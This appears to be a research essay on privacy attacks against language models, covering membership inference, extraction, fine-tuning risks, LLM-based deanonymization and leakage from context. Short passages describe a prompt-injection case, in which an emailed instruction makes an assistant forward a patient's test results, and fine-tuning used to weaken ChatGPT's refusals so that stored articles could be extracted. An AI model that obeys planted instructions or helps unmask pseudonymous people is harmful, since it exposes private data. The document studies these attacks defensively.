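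Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used classifiers that never consulted the model under attack to show how serious the problem was. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack on WikiMIA identified 43.2% of members. A classifier that only looked at which words a page contained identified 94.7%, and one that only checked the dates mentioned in the text identified 52.3%. Similar methods beat the best published attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined. One benchmark used research papers from two consecutive months, and even there a few fashionable terms revealed the date.

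In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how the dates of the test passages affected one attack's results. Against the largest Pythia model, the attack's AUC was 0.58 when all the Wikipedia passages came from the same period, and 0.80 when the non-members (passages outside the training data) were newer. When members and non-members were comparable, none of the five attacks tested exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any source of text except computer code.

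### Why the attacks fail

Duan's team offers two explanations. Developers train language models on enormous datasets, usually for about one pass, so each passage has little effect on the model. Documents also share a lot of text, which makes members harder to distinguish from non-members. The AUC of the team's attacks rose steadily with the number of passes a model had made over the same text.

Morris's team developed a formula to predict how well the low-loss rule would do for a given model size and amount of data, then trained new models to test it. The table gives the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate, and guessing gives 0.5 here.

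| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Modern language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B trained on nearly 1,900. At those ratios, the formula predicts that the low-loss rule will do no better than guessing. The formula doesn't cover stronger attacks, and the low-loss rule was already the weakest method for image classifiers.

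### What the strongest attack finds

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) on models with up to a billion parameters. They trained more than 4,000 models and used 128 reference models per attack. When models were trained for a single pass on 20 tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend as models grew. The attack therefore detected a modest signal that weaker attacks had missed. An outsider could not afford to train 128 copies of a leading commercial model to run this attack.

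Repetition raised the average success of the attack. The AUC was 0.62 for a model that saw all of its data once and 0.74 for an identical model that saw half of the data twice. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes caught fewer members after the later passes, so repetition did not clearly make it easier to identify a few people with near certainty.

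Dataset size had a less simple effect than the second prediction suggests. Hayes's team trained one type of model for a single pass on datasets of 50,000 to 10 million examples. The attack worked best at around a million examples, with an AUC of 0.75, and its AUC was below 0.7 at both extremes. The attack may have done worse on the smallest dataset because a model that has seen only 50,000 examples once has learned very little.

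Detecting that a passage was in the training data is also much easier than extracting it. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Morris's team found models for which membership inference scored 0.97 while extraction recovered nothing.

### Training further on a small dataset

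A hospital would probably take a general language model and train it further on its own letters (fine-tuning) rather than train one from scratch. The letters are confidential, and they form a small dataset that the model may be trained on many times, so the third prediction implies a much higher risk than in pretraining.

The results on repetition support this. Duan's team notes that earlier papers with successful attacks mostly studied fine-tuned models or models trained for more than ten passes over their data. Researchers still design attacks for fine-tuned models, as in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026).

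Suppose the hospital trains an adapter with ten million parameters on 2,000 letters of 3,000 characters each. At two bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 20 million bits, while the letters would compress to roughly six million bits. The adapter would therefore have enough capacity to store every letter, although that doesn't show that training would store them.

The sensitivity mentioned in the prediction increases the harm from a leak, but mentioning HIV does not make a letter easier to extract. Confidential letters may be safer in one respect, because they do not appear all over the web.

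Fine-tuning can also make a model output text from an earlier stage of training, which the work on classifiers gave little reason to expect. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken ChatGPT's refusals and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from OpenAI's original training data, not the fine-tuning data.

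Researchers disagree about how much text fine-tuning can release. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper that Cooper criticizes, reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. But it counted every match of five or more words and pooled the matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contained. The prompts also included detailed summaries of each excerpt, which made it easier to produce the original wording by chance, and the paper had no comparison with books that the models could not have seen. Cooper, who co-wrote three of the studies of books and Wikipedia discussed above, accepts that the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are genuine. Those matches are enough to show that the models released stored text, but not that they released most of a book.

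### Guessing who wrote something

A language model can also expose people whose text it has never stored. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Beyond Memorization* that language models can infer personal attributes from what somebody has written, on a scale that was not possible before. Neither anonymizing the text first nor training the models to refuse harmful requests prevented this. They also warned about chatbots that draw out personal information through innocent-looking questions.

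Suppose Maria writes under a pseudonym about her bees, an old harmonium and the tram she takes to work. A model that has learned which cities have trams and how different people tend to write may guess where she lives and roughly how old she is. Because it learned those patterns from millions of other people, this is not a privacy violation by McSherry's test, but that would hardly reassure her.

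*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) links pseudonymous accounts to real identities or to each other. Narayanan and Shmatikov needed a table of ratings and dates to identify Netflix subscribers. A language model can extract comparable facts from ordinary posts, search for accounts with similar facts, and rank the candidates. The paper reports that this works better than older methods and needs only publicly available models. Each step looks like harmless summarizing or searching, so the companies that run the models would struggle to detect the attack.

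The paper concludes that pseudonymity no longer meaningfully protects people online. That seems too strong for someone who has posted only twice or has no other account to match. But the fourth prediction has clearly held, and with fewer restrictions. The warfarin formula could reveal a genotype only because its developers had built that link into it, whereas a general language model has learned a vast number of such links that nobody chose.

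The role of model access also differs. Researchers studying classifiers asked how much a model added to what an attacker could already guess by imputation, whereas here the attacker uses the language model to impute.

### Private text that was never in the training data

The research on classifiers mostly assumed that private data entered a model through training. A language model can also get private data from its context, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and any notes saved from earlier conversations. If a hospital's assistant has Maria's letter in its context, it can repeat the letter without having memorized it during training.

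Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen, and it copied both kinds equally often. They wanted to show that copying is not evidence of memorization, but the result also means that the model can repeat text in its context word for word, whatever the source.

Telling a language model to keep its context secret is weak protection. When He and colleagues attacked recommenders built from language models, ordinary requests for recommendations could still reveal whose history was in the prompt.

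The exposure grows when a developer connects the model to files and lets it act, as in the systems that NIST describes. Suppose an assistant can read Maria's email and send messages. A stranger could send her an email telling the assistant to forward her test results. If the assistant treats those instructions as hers, it forwards the results, even though the stranger never had access to her account.

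Differentially private training would not help, because the letter was never training data. The remedy is simpler than for memorized text. The hospital can stop the assistant from reading any file that the person asking cannot open.

Context also affects whether models reproduce memorized text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still output training passages when retrieved documents are added to their context. The documents lowered the overall rate, but many passages remained extractable, and some became extractable only when the documents were added.

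### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers usually train a classifier on the same records many times, but train a language model on most of its data about once. However, one pass over the web may include the same quotation thousands of times and a particular forum post only once, so the number of passes is a misleading measure of how often a model has seen a text. Order also matters. Hayes's team found that passages were more exposed if the model had seen them near the end of training, and in a single pass some people's text has to come last.

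A language model's output can also carry far more information than a classifier's. A choice among 100 diagnoses carries at most 6.6 bits, but a reply of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 8,300 bits, enough for a short medical record. Attackers had to infer private data from small differences in a classifier's confidence, while a language model may print private text directly.

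The hardest difference to deal with is that nobody can say exactly what counts as one person's record in a language model's training text. A hospital's table has one row for Maria, but in a collection of emails, her diagnosis might appear in a message she wrote, a reply that quotes it, and her sister's paraphrase. Duan's team found that 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia passages supposedly outside the training data also appeared inside it. For computer code, the share was 76.9%.

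Membership attacks handle near-copies of training text badly. When Duan's team replaced one random token in passages that a model had trained on, an attack set to flag 10% of real non-members flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages. These results are correct by the usual definition, because the altered passages were not in the training data. But they would be useless to Maria, because a copy of her email with one word changed still reveals her diagnosis.

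Differential privacy has the same difficulty, because the usual guarantee covers each document separately, just as it covers each photograph of a person separately. To protect the diagnosis itself, the developer would first have to find every document that mentions it, including the ones Maria doesn't know about.
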